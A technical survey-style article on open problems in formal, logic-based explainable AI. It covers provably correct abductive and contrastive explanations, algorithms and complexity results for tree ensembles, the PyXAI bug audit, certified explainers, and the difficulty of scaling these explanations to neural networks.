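# Open challenges in formal explainable AI

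## What a formal explanation is and which problems were left open

Formal explainable AI is a field of computer science that explains the decisions of machine-learning models and proves that the explanations are correct. A typical explanation of a loan decision is a short list of facts about the applicant, such as income and length of employment, with a guarantee that the model would have made the same decision whatever the rest of the application said. The field is also called logic-based or symbolic explainable AI. It emerged in 2018 and 2019, according to *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024), a survey by one of its founders.

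Most of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input and return one class from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "decline". The input consists of features, such as age, income or the brightness of one pixel. Each feature has a range of possible values, and the feature space is the set of all combinations of these values. An instance is one input together with the class the model gives it. An explanation usually covers a single instance. For example, it explains why the model declined a particular applicant, rather than how the model classifies applicants in general.

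Feature spaces grow quickly as features are added. Four yes/no features give 16 points, which a person can check by hand, but a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and no computer could list all the images of that size. Researchers therefore leave the checking to a solver, a program that takes a set of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. SAT solvers work on true/false variables, SMT solvers add arithmetic, and MILP solvers handle linear inequalities over real and whole numbers. To use a solver, they must first write the model as constraints.

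### What can go wrong without a proof

The best-known explanation tools use none of this. LIME samples inputs close to the instance, classifies them with the model, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses the coefficients as importance scores. SHAP also scores each feature. It averages how much the model's expected output changes when the feature's value becomes known, over all sets of other features that might already be known, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory whose fitness for this purpose is disputed. Anchors instead returns a set of features chosen so that the class very probably stays the same when the other features vary according to some distribution. All three are model-agnostic, meaning that they query the model as a black box and don't analyze its inner workings.

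*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) illustrates the danger with an invented example. Bessie and Clive apply to the same bank for a loan, and the bank approves hers but declines his. The bank's AI gives them both the same explanation, that their age is in the range 30–45 and their income is in the range 50K–70K. The decisions must therefore differ because of some feature that neither explanation mentions.

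The two authors add that, in earlier tests, situations like this one occurred up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. The figure comes from *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), who trained boosted trees (models that add up the scores of many small decision trees) on five datasets. They used LIME and Anchors to explain every distinct instance, then used a solver to check whether any possible input shared the values in the explanation but fell into another class.

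| Dataset | Distinct instances | LIME explanations that fail | Anchors explanations that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (*adult*) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending Club loans | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% |

The 99.7% is the share of Anchors explanations on the German credit data for which a counterexample exists somewhere in the feature space. It does not count pairs of real applicants like Bessie and Clive, and some of the counterexamples may describe people who could not exist. Anchors is also designed only to give explanations that hold with high probability, and on the Lending Club data, which is also about loans, its explanations failed in 3.0% of cases. Still, the experiment establishes that on four of the five datasets most of these explanations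 are not sufficient reasons in the strict sense, and that a solver was needed to tell which ones were.

But clashes between real inputs do occur. In a toy model of animal species from the same study, Anchors explained that a pit viper is classed as a reptile because it has no hair, teeth or fins and produces no milk. The dataset also contains a toad that meets all four conditions, but the model classes it as an amphibian.

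### The definitions

Let $F = \{1, \dots, m\}$ be the set of features, $\mathbb{F}$ the feature space, $\kappa$ the classifier and $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ the input whose class needs explaining. In the current form of the definitions, which Marques-Silva (2026) gives in *Trustable Explainable AI*, a set of features $X$ is a *weak abductive explanation* if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

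This means that every input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $X$ gets the same class as $v$. Clive's explanation fails this test because Bessie's application has the same age range and income range as his but a different class.

The set of all features always guarantees the class, since only $v$ itself agrees with $v$ on every feature, but it is useless as an explanation. An *abductive explanation* is therefore a weak abductive explanation from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. Even decision trees, which have a reputation for being readable, are usually explained by a path from root to leaf that guarantees the class but often includes unnecessary tests. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments on trees from state-of-the-art learning programs in which often more than 80% of the paths included such tests.

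An abductive explanation is minimal if it contains no dispensable feature, even if a smaller one exists. The same decision may have one minimal explanation with two features and another with nine. Finding the smallest explanation is computationally much harder than finding a minimal one.

The second kind of explanation answers "Why not the other class?". A set $Y$ is a *weak contrastive explanation* if

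$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in F \setminus Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq \kappa(v),$$

that is, if some change confined to the features in $Y$ leads to a different class. A *contrastive explanation* is again a weak one with nothing to spare. For a declined applicant it names a set of features whose change could turn the refusal into an approval.

Finally, a feature $i$ is *relevant* to the decision if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation:

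$$\exists X \subseteq F.\ i \in X \ \text{ and } X \text{ is an abductive explanation}.$$

Someone who wants to know whether gender played a part in a refusal can ask the question in this form. A single explanation that omits gender does not rule this out, because another explanation might include it.

### Computing an explanation by deletion

The condition for a weak abductive explanation is monotone, meaning that a set of features that satisfies it still does when more features are added. If fixing income and age guarantees the decision, then fixing income, age and postcode does too, because fixing another feature only removes inputs the guarantee has to cover. Therefore, if a set fails the condition, so do all its subsets.

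This is why a simple procedure, the deletion algorithm, works. It starts with all features fixed at the instance's values and goes through them one at a time. For each feature, it uses the solver to check whether any input agrees with the instance on all the other fixed features but belongs to a different class. If no such input exists, the algorithm frees the feature permanently. Otherwise the feature stays fixed. After one pass, which takes one solver call per feature, the features still fixed form an abductive explanation.

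The final set still guarantees the decision, because the algorithm freed a feature only after proving that the guarantee would hold without it. The set is also minimal. When the algorithm kept feature $i$, the current set contained the final set and failed to guarantee the decision without $i$. By monotonicity, the final set also fails without $i$. Removing several features fails too, because it leaves a subset of a set that has already failed. If the condition were not monotone, a feature that the algorithm had to keep early on might become unnecessary later, so a single pass would not prove that the set is minimal.

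Marques-Silva and Ignatiev run the procedure on a neural network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and one neuron that computes $t = \max(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5,\ 0)$. The class is 1 if $t > 0$ and 0 otherwise. For the input (0,0), the sum is −0.5, so $t = 0$ and the class is 0. The other three inputs give $t = 0.5$ or $t = 1.5$ and class 1, so the network computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$".

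A linear solver cannot take the maximum directly, so the encoding splits the sum into a positive part $t$ and a negative part $s$:

$$x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 = t - s, \qquad t, s \geq 0,$$

with a switch $z$ that forces $t = 0$ when $z = 1$ and $s = 0$ when $z = 0$. The instance is (1,0), with class 1.

1. The algorithm frees $x_1$, keeps $x_2 = 0$, and asks for an input of class 0. The solver finds $x_1 = 0$: the sum is −0.5, so $z = 1$, $t = 0$ and $s = 0.5$, and all constraints hold. The class can change, and feature 1 has to stay.
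2. With $x_1 = 1$ fixed, the algorithm frees $x_2$ and asks again for class 0. Class 0 requires $t = 0$, and then the equation gives $s = -0.5 - x_2$, which is negative for both values of $x_2$. The constraints have no solution, and feature 2 goes.

The set {1} remains. The class is 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1. The only contrastive explanation here also happens to be {1}, because setting $x_1$ to 0 while $x_2$ stays at 0 changes the class.

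### Several explanations for one decision

In larger models, a decision usually has more than one explanation, and the order in which the algorithm visits the features determines which one it returns. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) shows this with a university admissions example that has only four yes/no features: work experience (W), first-time applicant (F), passed the entrance exam (E) and good grades (G). The classifier computes a probability from these features and admits the applicant if it is at least 0.5.

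An applicant with all four features gets in, at a probability of 0.997. The decision has three abductive explanations: {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}. If the deletion algorithm tries W first, it can free W but must keep the rest, which gives {F, E, G}. If it tries F first, it ends with {W, G}. Both explanations are correct, but the first leaves out work experience and the second leaves out the exam. All four features are relevant, but none appears in every explanation.

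The same applicant has five contrastive explanations. Losing any single feature still leaves a probability of at least 0.56, but five of the six possible pairs lead to rejection:

| Features that change | Probability of admission |
|---|---|
| W and G | 0.006 |
| F and G | 0.12 |
| W and F | 0.14 |
| E and G | 0.26 |
| W and E | 0.29 |
| F and E | 0.91 (still admitted) |

Each of the five pairs shares at least one feature with each of the three abductive explanations. {F, E}, the pair that leaves the decision unchanged, shares none with {W, G}. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets has at least one element in common with each of them. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the general theorem behind this example in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. The abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and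 vice versa.

If a set $X$ misses some contrastive explanation $Y$, then fixing $X$ leaves all of $Y$ free. A change within $Y$ can then alter the class, so $X$ is not sufficient. If $X$ hits every contrastive explanation, the free features contain no complete contrastive explanation. No change to them can alter the class, so $X$ is sufficient.

In practice, the theorem lets a program list explanations one after another. Each explanation of one kind restricts where those of the other kind can lie, and the program can use this to decide where to search next. Ignatiev and colleagues describe the resulting algorithm as the first for enumerating abductive explanations. The theorem also implies that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one, so a test for relevance can use either kind.

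### Where the ideas came from

Shih and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, used an approach called compilation. They converted Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from a graph of dependencies between variables, into decision diagrams. A decision diagram resembles a flowchart in which each node tests one feature and each path ends in yes or no. It gives the same answer as the original classifier on every input. Once the diagram is built, a program can use it to find explanations efficiently. The researchers called these prime-implicant explanations, after a concept from Boolean logic.

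In one case study, Shih and colleagues use a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes. Its diagram has 630 nodes, and a single classification as Republican has 30 explanations, the shortest of which contains nine votes. Building the diagram is the computationally demanding step. They proved that it is NP-hard even for the simplest Bayesian classifiers, and their bound on the diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of features.

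Later that year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, dropped the diagram. They wrote the model as constraints and computed each explanation on demand, using the deletion algorithm to direct calls to a solver. The term "abductive explanation" comes from abduction, which in logic is the task of finding hypotheses that, together with background knowledge, entail an observation. Here the observation is the class, the background knowledge is the model, and the hypotheses are the feature values. Their approach works for any model that can be expressed as constraints, and they tried it on small neural networks with one hidden layer. Marques-Silva points out that the two groups' definitions are equivalent, and "abductive explanation" has become the more common term.

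The mathematics behind both papers goes back to 1987, when Raymond Reiter published a theory of diagnosis. It concerns a device whose observed behaviour contradicts the logical description of how it should work. The theory considers minimal groups of components that cannot all be working correctly, and minimal groups whose failure would explain the observed behaviour. Each collection consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. Ignatiev and colleagues apply this to classifiers by deliberately creating a contradiction. They combine the instance's values and the model with the false statement that the model gives some other class. A minimal set of values that suffices for the contradiction is an abductive explanation, and a minimal set whose removal lifts the contradiction is a contrastive explanation.

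Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the deletion algorithm to 1991 work on linear programs with no solution. They note that Leslie Valiant used the same scheme in 1984, and mention a suggestion that it is already implicit in John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* of 1843.

### The list of open problems

By 2022 the field had efficient algorithms for explaining decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and several other families of models. Explaining random forests was hard in theory, but solvers worked well in practice. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev then described the problems that were still open.

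The first open problem was scaling to neural networks and Bayesian networks. The deletion algorithm needs one solver call per feature, and for a neural network each call is an NP-hard problem. According to Bassan's 2025 talk *Formal XAI*, neural network verifiers, the specialised programs that prove properties of networks, could handle fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about ten million in 2023–2025, but still cannot handle state-of-the-art models. The original definition requires an explanation to hold over the entire feature space. Despite better verifiers, Marques-Silva sees "no observable improvements" on such explanations for neural networks since the first experiments. Progress has come from guarantees that cover only a neighbourhood of the instance. For Bayesian networks, the compilation approach is still under development, most recently in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class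 Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026).

Another open problem was the length of explanations. An explanation guaranteed to hold for all inputs tends to need many features. In the 2019 experiments on the German credit data, which has 21 features, Anchors named 2.2 features on average. The provably sufficient explanations computed by Ignatiev and colleagues averaged 9.0, and even the smallest possible ones averaged 6.3. Applicants may well prefer two reasons to nine, but nearly all the short explanations were wrong in the strict sense. As a remedy, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev pointed to explanations that hold with high probability instead of certainty.

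The definition is open to doubt because its formula quantifies over every point in the feature space, including impossible inputs such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. If such a point has a different class, it counts as a counterexample, and the explanation needs more features to exclude it. In 2022, work on restricting the feature space to realistic inputs was only preliminary.

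The remaining items share a single line. Feature aggregation means treating a group of features, such as a patch of pixels, as one unit. Preferred explanations respond to the admissions problem above. When a decision has several correct explanations, some principle should determine which one a person sees. The other item is going beyond classification, for example to regression models, which predict a number. The definitions have since proved fairly easy to extend. Marques-Silva replaces "the same class" with "an output within a chosen distance δ of the original" and leaves the rest unchanged.

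His 2024 survey also added new open problems. One was feature attribution, the numerical scores that most users of explanation tools expect. After a series of papers had criticised the Shapley values behind SHAP, researchers began to derive importance scores from abductive explanations instead. Another was certifying the explainers, because a proof about a model is only as reliable as the program that produces it. Until then, work on certified explainers had concentrated on monotonic classifiers, a special class in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. He also asked when one may explain a complex model through a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate it. An explanation proven correct for the surrogate may be false for the original, and it was unclear how much of the rigour survives.

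Other researchers list different open problems. Bassan lists proofs for other forms of explanation and formal certification during training, alongside scalability and more work on computational complexity. There is also a more basic disagreement about definitions. The founders of formal explainable AI regard them as settled, but *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research as a whole, still lists how to define an explanation formally as an open problem, under the label "holy grail". In a survey included in the same paper, 41.9% of respondents reported difficulty understanding explanation results or conveying them to end users.

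## Tree ensembles: exact explanations that scale, and bugs in the software

Formal explainable AI has had its main success with decision trees and the models built from them. Collections of trees often predict better than neural networks on tabular data, such as loan applications or blood tests, so people use them in practice. Solvers can explain many of these tree-based models exactly, over the entire feature space.

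### One tree

A decision tree routes an input from the root to a leaf by testing one feature at a time. To check whether a set of fixed features guarantees the class, a program searches each path that ends in another class for a test that contradicts a fixed value. If every such path contains a contradiction, no input with those values can reach another class. Each step of the deletion algorithm therefore requires one pass through the tree instead of solving an NP-hard problem, and the total time grows polynomially with the size of the tree.

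The same walk gives the contrastive explanations. Each path to another class yields the set of features on which the instance fails a test along that path. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets among these, so a tree with 50 leaves has fewer than 50 of them for any instance.

An explanation read off the path that the instance took can include unnecessary tests. Suppose a bank approves anyone who passes at least one of five checks, and its tree runs the checks in order and stops at the first pass. An applicant who passes only the fifth check follows a path with five tests. The deletion algorithm first frees the first check, allowing it to pass or fail. The only path to a refusal still requires the fifth check to fail, which contradicts its fixed value, so the algorithm drops the first check from the explanation. It drops the second, third and fourth for the same reason, leaving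 only the fifth.

A better tree would not help, because any tree for this rule must look at all five checks before it refuses someone. If the first four fail and the last one passes, the tree approves the applicant at the end of an equally long path, although the last check alone was enough.

Such paths often make up more than 80% of a tree's paths in practice, but this figure doesn't measure how many tests could be removed from a typical one. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a fictional bank manager, Mrs Long, whose applicants complain that the explanations from her new "interpretable" model are obscure.

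### The quarrel over interpretable models

The story is aimed at a position associated with Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In 2019 she argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, because the explanations can misrepresent the model, and should instead use models they can read directly, such as small trees. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), Marques-Silva calls it a myth that some models are intrinsically interpretable. His running example is a tree from an algorithm that optimises both size and accuracy, so nobody can blame careless training. By 2026 he considered the case for interpretable models "largely discredited".

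That is too strong. His argument depends on equating interpretability with short, irreducible explanations, a choice he makes after noting that a rigorous definition may not exist. A path with superfluous tests is still a weak abductive explanation, since it guarantees the decision, and the reader can find it without software. On a tree of depth four, the superfluous tests add a line or two. Redundancy does more harm when someone wants to know whether a particular feature mattered, because a feature such as gender may appear on the path without affecting the outcome.

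Rudin's group has since moved some way towards the formal side. Different decision trees can compute the same function while testing features in a different order. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025), by McTavish, Rudin and colleagues, converts a tree into a minimal logical formula that does not depend on the order. The formula also shows when the known features are enough to determine a prediction despite missing values. Checking this is the same as checking whether the known features form a weak abductive explanation.

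Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, objected that the conversion can take exponential time and memory, and that all the tasks it is used for can be solved in polynomial time. Both camps now accept that some conditions on the path are there only because of how the tree was built. They still disagree here mostly about which algorithm should remove them.

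### Why many trees are harder than one

A random forest consists of many trees trained on different samples of the data, each of which votes for a class. In boosted trees, each tree adds a number to the score of one class, and the class with the highest total wins. A counterexample requires one path from every tree, and these paths must be compatible with each other and together produce a different winner. With a hundred trees of eight leaves each, there are $8^{100}$ ways to choose the paths, or about $10^{90}$.

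*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) attributes the difficulty of explaining a tree ensemble to the number of trees. An ensemble with a small, fixed number of trees can be explained efficiently. With three trees, for example, a program can try every combination of leaves, one from each tree. With many trees, the problem is hard even if each tree is tiny.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, show that for forests that use majority voting, deciding whether a set of features is an abductive explanation is $D^P$-complete. A $D^P$ problem combines one question from NP with one from coNP. Here the coNP question is whether the set guarantees the forest's decision, meaning that no counterexample exists. The NP question is whether every feature in the set is needed for that guarantee, which can be shown by giving a counterexample for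 each feature when it is dropped.

The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a forest. The formula has the form "$t_1$ or $t_2$ or … or $t_n$", where each term $t_i$ is a list of conditions that must all hold. The forest has one tree per term, which votes for class 1 if the term's conditions hold and for class 0 otherwise, plus $n-1$ trees that always vote for class 1. If at least one term is true, class 1 gets at least $n$ of the $2n-1$ votes and wins. If none is true, class 0 wins by $n$ to $n-1$. The forest computes the formula, so identifying its abductive explanations also solves a problem about formulas that was already known to be $D^P$-complete. The result also holds for boosted trees, since a majority-vote forest can be rewritten as boosted trees without growing too much.

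This means that no algorithm can be fast on every possible forest, unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. It doesn't settle how hard the problem is for the forests people actually train.

### A forest as a logic problem

Izza and colleagues illustrate their encoding with three small trees that classify irises by the length and width of their sepals and petals, in centimetres:

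1. If the sepal length is at most 5.55, the first tree votes versicolor for a sepal width of at most 2.75 and setosa otherwise. For longer sepals it votes versicolor if the petal width is at most 1.55 and virginica otherwise.
2. The second tree votes setosa if the petal width is at most 0.75. Otherwise it votes versicolor if the petal length is at most 4.75, and virginica if it is greater.
3. The third tree also votes setosa if the petal width is at most 0.75. Otherwise it votes versicolor up to a petal width of 1.65 and virginica above that.

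A flower with a sepal of 6.0 by 3.5 and a petal of 1.4 by 0.2 gets one vote for versicolor and two for setosa.

Petal width can take infinitely many values, but the forest compares it with only three thresholds: 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65. These divide the range into four intervals, and the forest treats all values within an interval alike, so a few true/false variables can represent the measurement without changing any prediction. Each path through a tree becomes an implication, such as "if petal width is at most 0.75, tree 2 votes setosa". Further constraints give each tree exactly one vote and require that some species other than setosa wins. SAT has no arithmetic, so a small logical circuit counts the votes.

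The deletion algorithm then runs as usual. Trees 2 and 3 vote setosa whatever the sepal length, sepal width and petal length are, so the solver finds no counterexample and the algorithm removes all three features. When the algorithm tries to free petal width as well, the solver finds that versicolor can win at a value of 1.0, so the explanation is petal width alone.

Boosted trees need a different tool because their votes are arbitrary real numbers. Earlier encodings handed the sums to an SMT solver. The newer ones use MaxSAT, in which the solver must satisfy a set of hard constraints and, within these, maximise a weighted sum. Let $W(c,x)$ be the total score of class $c$ on input $x$. To test whether a set $X$ guarantees class $c$, the solver computes for every other class $c'$

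$$\max_{x}\ \big(W(c',x) - W(c,x)\big) \quad \text{subject to } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X.$$

If every maximum is negative, no rival class can catch up and $X$ is sufficient.

In a boosted iris model with two trees per species, a flower with a petal length of 1.4 scores 0.723 for setosa. If only the petal length is fixed, the setosa score stays at 0.723, because both setosa trees test only that feature. Versicolor can reach at most 0.361 + 0.280 = 0.641, and virginica stays at −0.416. Setosa therefore always wins by at least 0.082, so petal length alone explains the decision.

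Much of the speed comes from skipping unnecessary work. Only the sign of the maximum matters, so the solver can stop once it finds a rival that wins or proves that none can. It also reuses conflicts found in earlier queries, since only the choice of fixed features changes between queries and the model stays the same. The encoding can grow exponentially in one respect, but Izza and colleagues consider this harmless for the ensembles they study, whose trees have a maximum depth between 3 and 8.

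### Run times, and explanations with ranges

An abductive explanation that fixes a patient's height at 1.82 metres does not cover someone who is 1.81 metres tall. An *inflated* explanation replaces the exact values with ranges that still guarantee the decision, such as a height of 1.80 to 2.50 metres and a weight of 90 to 150 kilograms. Many sets of ranges may be correct. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) compute the set that covers the largest share of the feature space.

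Two solvers alternate. The first proposes the largest box of ranges around the instance that no known counterexample rules out, starting with the whole feature space. The second searches the box for an input with a different class. If it finds one, the first solver must exclude that region and propose a new box. If the second solver finds none, the box is correct, and it is also the largest possible because every larger candidate has already failed.

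The experiments used 12 datasets and ran on an ordinary desktop processor. The table shows six of the datasets, with average times in seconds and coverage as a percentage of the feature space.

| Dataset (features) | Forest, inflated: time | Forest, most general: time | Forest coverage, inflated → most general | Boosted, inflated: time | Boosted, most general: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (6) | 0.21 | 0.14 | 52.42 → 53.61 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
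| Iris (4) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 9.65 → 9.85 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Thyroid (21) | 0.41 | 2.19 | 2.59 → 8.94 | 0.27 | 1.56 |
| Bupa (6) | 0.15 | 13.02 | 0.39 → 4.20 | 1.26 | 18.92 |
| Ecoli (7) | 0.87 | 54.23 | 3.19 → 7.15 | 6.88 | 83.84 |
| Wine (13) | 0.27 | 196.06 | 1.51 → 3.49 | 0.26 | 3.80 |

An ordinary inflated explanation of a forest took less than a second on every dataset. The most general one took 33 seconds on average across the datasets, and every run on the forests finished within the 15-minute limit. These times depend on using Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear inequalities, to generate the candidate boxes. With a MaxSAT solver instead, 20 of the 25 wine instances timed out.

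On the car and iris data, the most general explanation covers only slightly more of the feature space than the ordinary one. On Bupa it covers about ten times as much, and on the wine data it also cuts the average explanation from 11.2 features to 4.3. By default, coverage counts every combination of feature values equally, however unlikely, so a tenfold gain does not necessarily mean the explanation applies to ten times as many real cases.

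All 12 datasets are small tables with 3 to 21 features. Even so, the encodings have become standard. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the SAT encoding of forests scalable and the MaxSAT method efficient. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reuses the boosted models and setup of the original MaxSAT study for new experiments, with a limit of five minutes per explanation.

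Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), however, still name the poor scalability of automated reasoning as the drawback of formal explanations. Scalability depends partly on the task. Finding one explanation for a decision is usually quick, but listing all the explanations for that decision can take far longer. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026), which uses another family of logic solvers, reports counts of forest explanations only for the instances that ran to completion.

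### Guaranteeing the confidence as well as the class

A boosted model with two classes also produces a measure of confidence. It adds up the trees' outputs to a score $S(x)$, predicts the positive class if the score is at least zero, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-S(x)}}.$$

A score of −5 gives $p \approx 0.0067$, a very confident negative, while a score of −0.1 gives $p \approx 0.475$, which is also classified as negative. An abductive explanation does not distinguish between the two. A doctor who reads that two symptoms guarantee the diagnosis "benign" may not realise that the guarantee includes patients whose predicted probability is close to 0.5.

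*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) measures this with the *minimum confidence threshold* of an explanation, the lowest confidence the model has on any input that the explanation covers. A solver finds it by moving the score as close to the decision boundary as the fixed features allow. The user can also set a confidence level and ask for a minimal set of features that guarantees both the class and at least that level.

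The deletion algorithm still works because the stricter condition is also monotone. Fixing another feature can raise the lowest confidence but never reduce it. When all features are fixed, the lowest confidence equals the model's confidence in the instance, so that is the highest threshold an explanation can be required to meet.

In their experiments on boosted trees, ordinary abductive explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had on the instance being explained. The stricter explanations guaranteed more and needed only a modest number of extra features. Adding those features seems worthwhile, but $p(x)$ is the model's own estimate, so if the model is badly calibrated, an explanation can guarantee high confidence in a wrong prediction.

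### The PyXAI audit

All these guarantees depend on the software implementing the theory correctly. *PyXAI* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the field's public tools, a Python library from the University of Artois in France that computes abductive and contrastive explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In November 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, some of whom maintain rival tools, published an audit of it, *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*.

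The audit checked the library's output against the definitions. For abductive explanations, the auditors counted sets of features that do not guarantee the decision separately from sets that do but include an unnecessary feature. They did the same for contrastive explanations. They reported incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they tried.

The PyXAI team admitted one bug in a reply on its website, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. The library mishandled tied votes among the trees in random forests with two classes, so some explanations did not guarantee the decision. The team fixed the error and added that such cases did not look frequent in the audit's figures and would probably become rarer with more trees.

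Ties are easy to get wrong because one class has to win them, so the constraint on votes must differ by one depending on which class the model predicted. The 2026 paper by Izza and colleagues contains a slip in this constraint. For a forest of $n$ trees that predicts the second class, the printed formula lets the first class win with $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ votes. This is right when $n$ is even, but with three trees it counts a single vote as a win. A program that followed the formula literally would accept false counterexamples and keep features it could drop.

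The PyXAI team rejected most of the other findings on the ground that the auditors had applied the wrong definition. PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions in the trees, such as "age over 5", whereas the auditors' definition uses the features and their exact values. The team gives the example of a model that recommends a medicine if

$$(A > 5 \text{ and } A \leq 30) \ \text{ or } \ (A > 5 \text{ and not } B),$$

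where $A$ is the patient's age and $B$ means that the patient has had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated patient of 25, PyXAI returns two explanations: "over 5 and at most 30", and "over 5 and not vaccinated". By the auditors' definition the second is not minimal, because it involves two features and the age of 25 is enough by itself.

PyXAI's version is more useful here, because a doctor who reads "age 25" sees nothing unusual, while "over 5" shows that the model would also give the medicine to a child of six. The auditors are unlikely to object to ranges as such, since three of the four had just published the work on most general explanations. A tool that reports conditions computes a different kind of explanation, and counting the difference as an error inflates the number of bugs. But a user who expects the textbook definition needs to know that the tool applies another one.

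The remaining disagreement concerns what PyXAI calls the domain theory, a set of constraints on how the conditions relate. Without it, a solver can make "age over 30" true while "age over 5" is false, and so find a change of class that no patient could produce. The team says the wrong contrastive explanations in two of the audit's examples disappear when the domain theory is in use, "as it should be". The algorithm is therefore not at fault, but its guarantee depends on how the user calls it.

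### What a certified explainer would need

An audit can find errors but cannot rule them out. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, went further for monotonic classifiers, which are unusually easy to explain because raising a feature never lowers the class. To test whether a set of features guarantees the decision, a program keeps those features fixed and classifies two inputs, one with all the other features at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest. Every other input that the explanation covers lies between these two, and so does its class, so if the two inputs get the same class, all the others get it too.

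Hurault and Marques-Silva wrote the algorithms and the proof of their correctness in Coq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They then generated the working explainer automatically from the proof, so that no programmer could introduce an error by rewriting it by hand. The proof shows that the output is a correct explanation for any monotonic classifier, and they extended it to a somewhat larger family of classifiers. It cannot show that the model a bank has deployed is monotonic.

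For forests and boosted trees, the explainer also relies on a solver with many thousands of lines of optimised code. Anyone can check a counterexample the solver finds by running the model on it, but if the solver reports that none exists, users must trust it unless it also outputs a proof that a much smaller program can verify. SAT solvers have been able to produce such proofs for years, and comparable methods for MaxSAT are more recent.

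A solver's proof applies only to the constraints the solver received. If the encoding breaks ties differently from the forest, the solver can correctly prove a statement about the constraints that is false for the model. A certified explainer for ensembles would therefore need a verified translation from the trained model into constraints. For boosted trees, that translation would have to reproduce the rounding errors the software makes when it adds up the scores, because rounding can reverse the order of two classes whose exact scores are nearly equal.

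## Neural networks: guarantees limited to a neighbourhood of the input

Solvers can explain most tree ensembles within seconds, with guarantees that hold over the entire feature space. For neural networks, they have managed this only on models of roughly a hundred neurons. Most researchers have therefore turned to a weaker guarantee that covers only inputs close to the instance being explained. This approach works on much larger networks, but it also changes what an explanation means.

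### The first experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues began with networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. They trained the networks on 12 small tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features and computed the explanations on a laptop. On every dataset, the MILP solver needed less than a second per explanation on average. The explanations were long, though, containing 60.5% of the features on average. In the Australian credit data, they ranged from one feature to all 14.

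Looking for the smallest explanation instead of a minimal one helped little. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, it cut the average length from 8.1 features to 7.1 but took almost seven times as long. On three of the datasets, the program could not process all the instances in half an hour.

Ignatiev and colleagues also tried their method on the 16 congressional votes that Shih and colleagues had used. For the Republican whose shortest explanation under the Bayesian classifier had nine votes, four neural networks gave explanations of three to five votes. Ignatiev and colleagues suggested that neural networks may generalise better. But the networks and the Bayesian classifier are different functions, so the shorter explanations reflect a difference between the models and don't show that one explanation method is better than the other.

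Images were much harder, even though the networks had just 15 or 20 neurons and only had to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. An explanation took 53 seconds on average to compute and contained about 500 of the 784 pixels (64%). The SMT solvers did not produce an explanation within an hour.

The deletion algorithm went through the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. It freed the top of the image but then had to keep the bottom to rule out the other digit, so the explanation was roughly the lower part of the picture. Ignatiev and colleagues called this explanation "perfectly correct from the logical perspective" but conceded that it gives no reasonable hint of why the image is a 1. Freeing the pixels far from the centre first gave explanations that looked more sensible.

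### Why the cost grows so fast

The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If it is known which case applies to each neuron, the network reduces to linear equations, which the solver can handle easily. But each neuron whose case is unknown doubles the number of possible combinations. Twenty such neurons give about a million combinations, and 64 give more than $10^{19}$.

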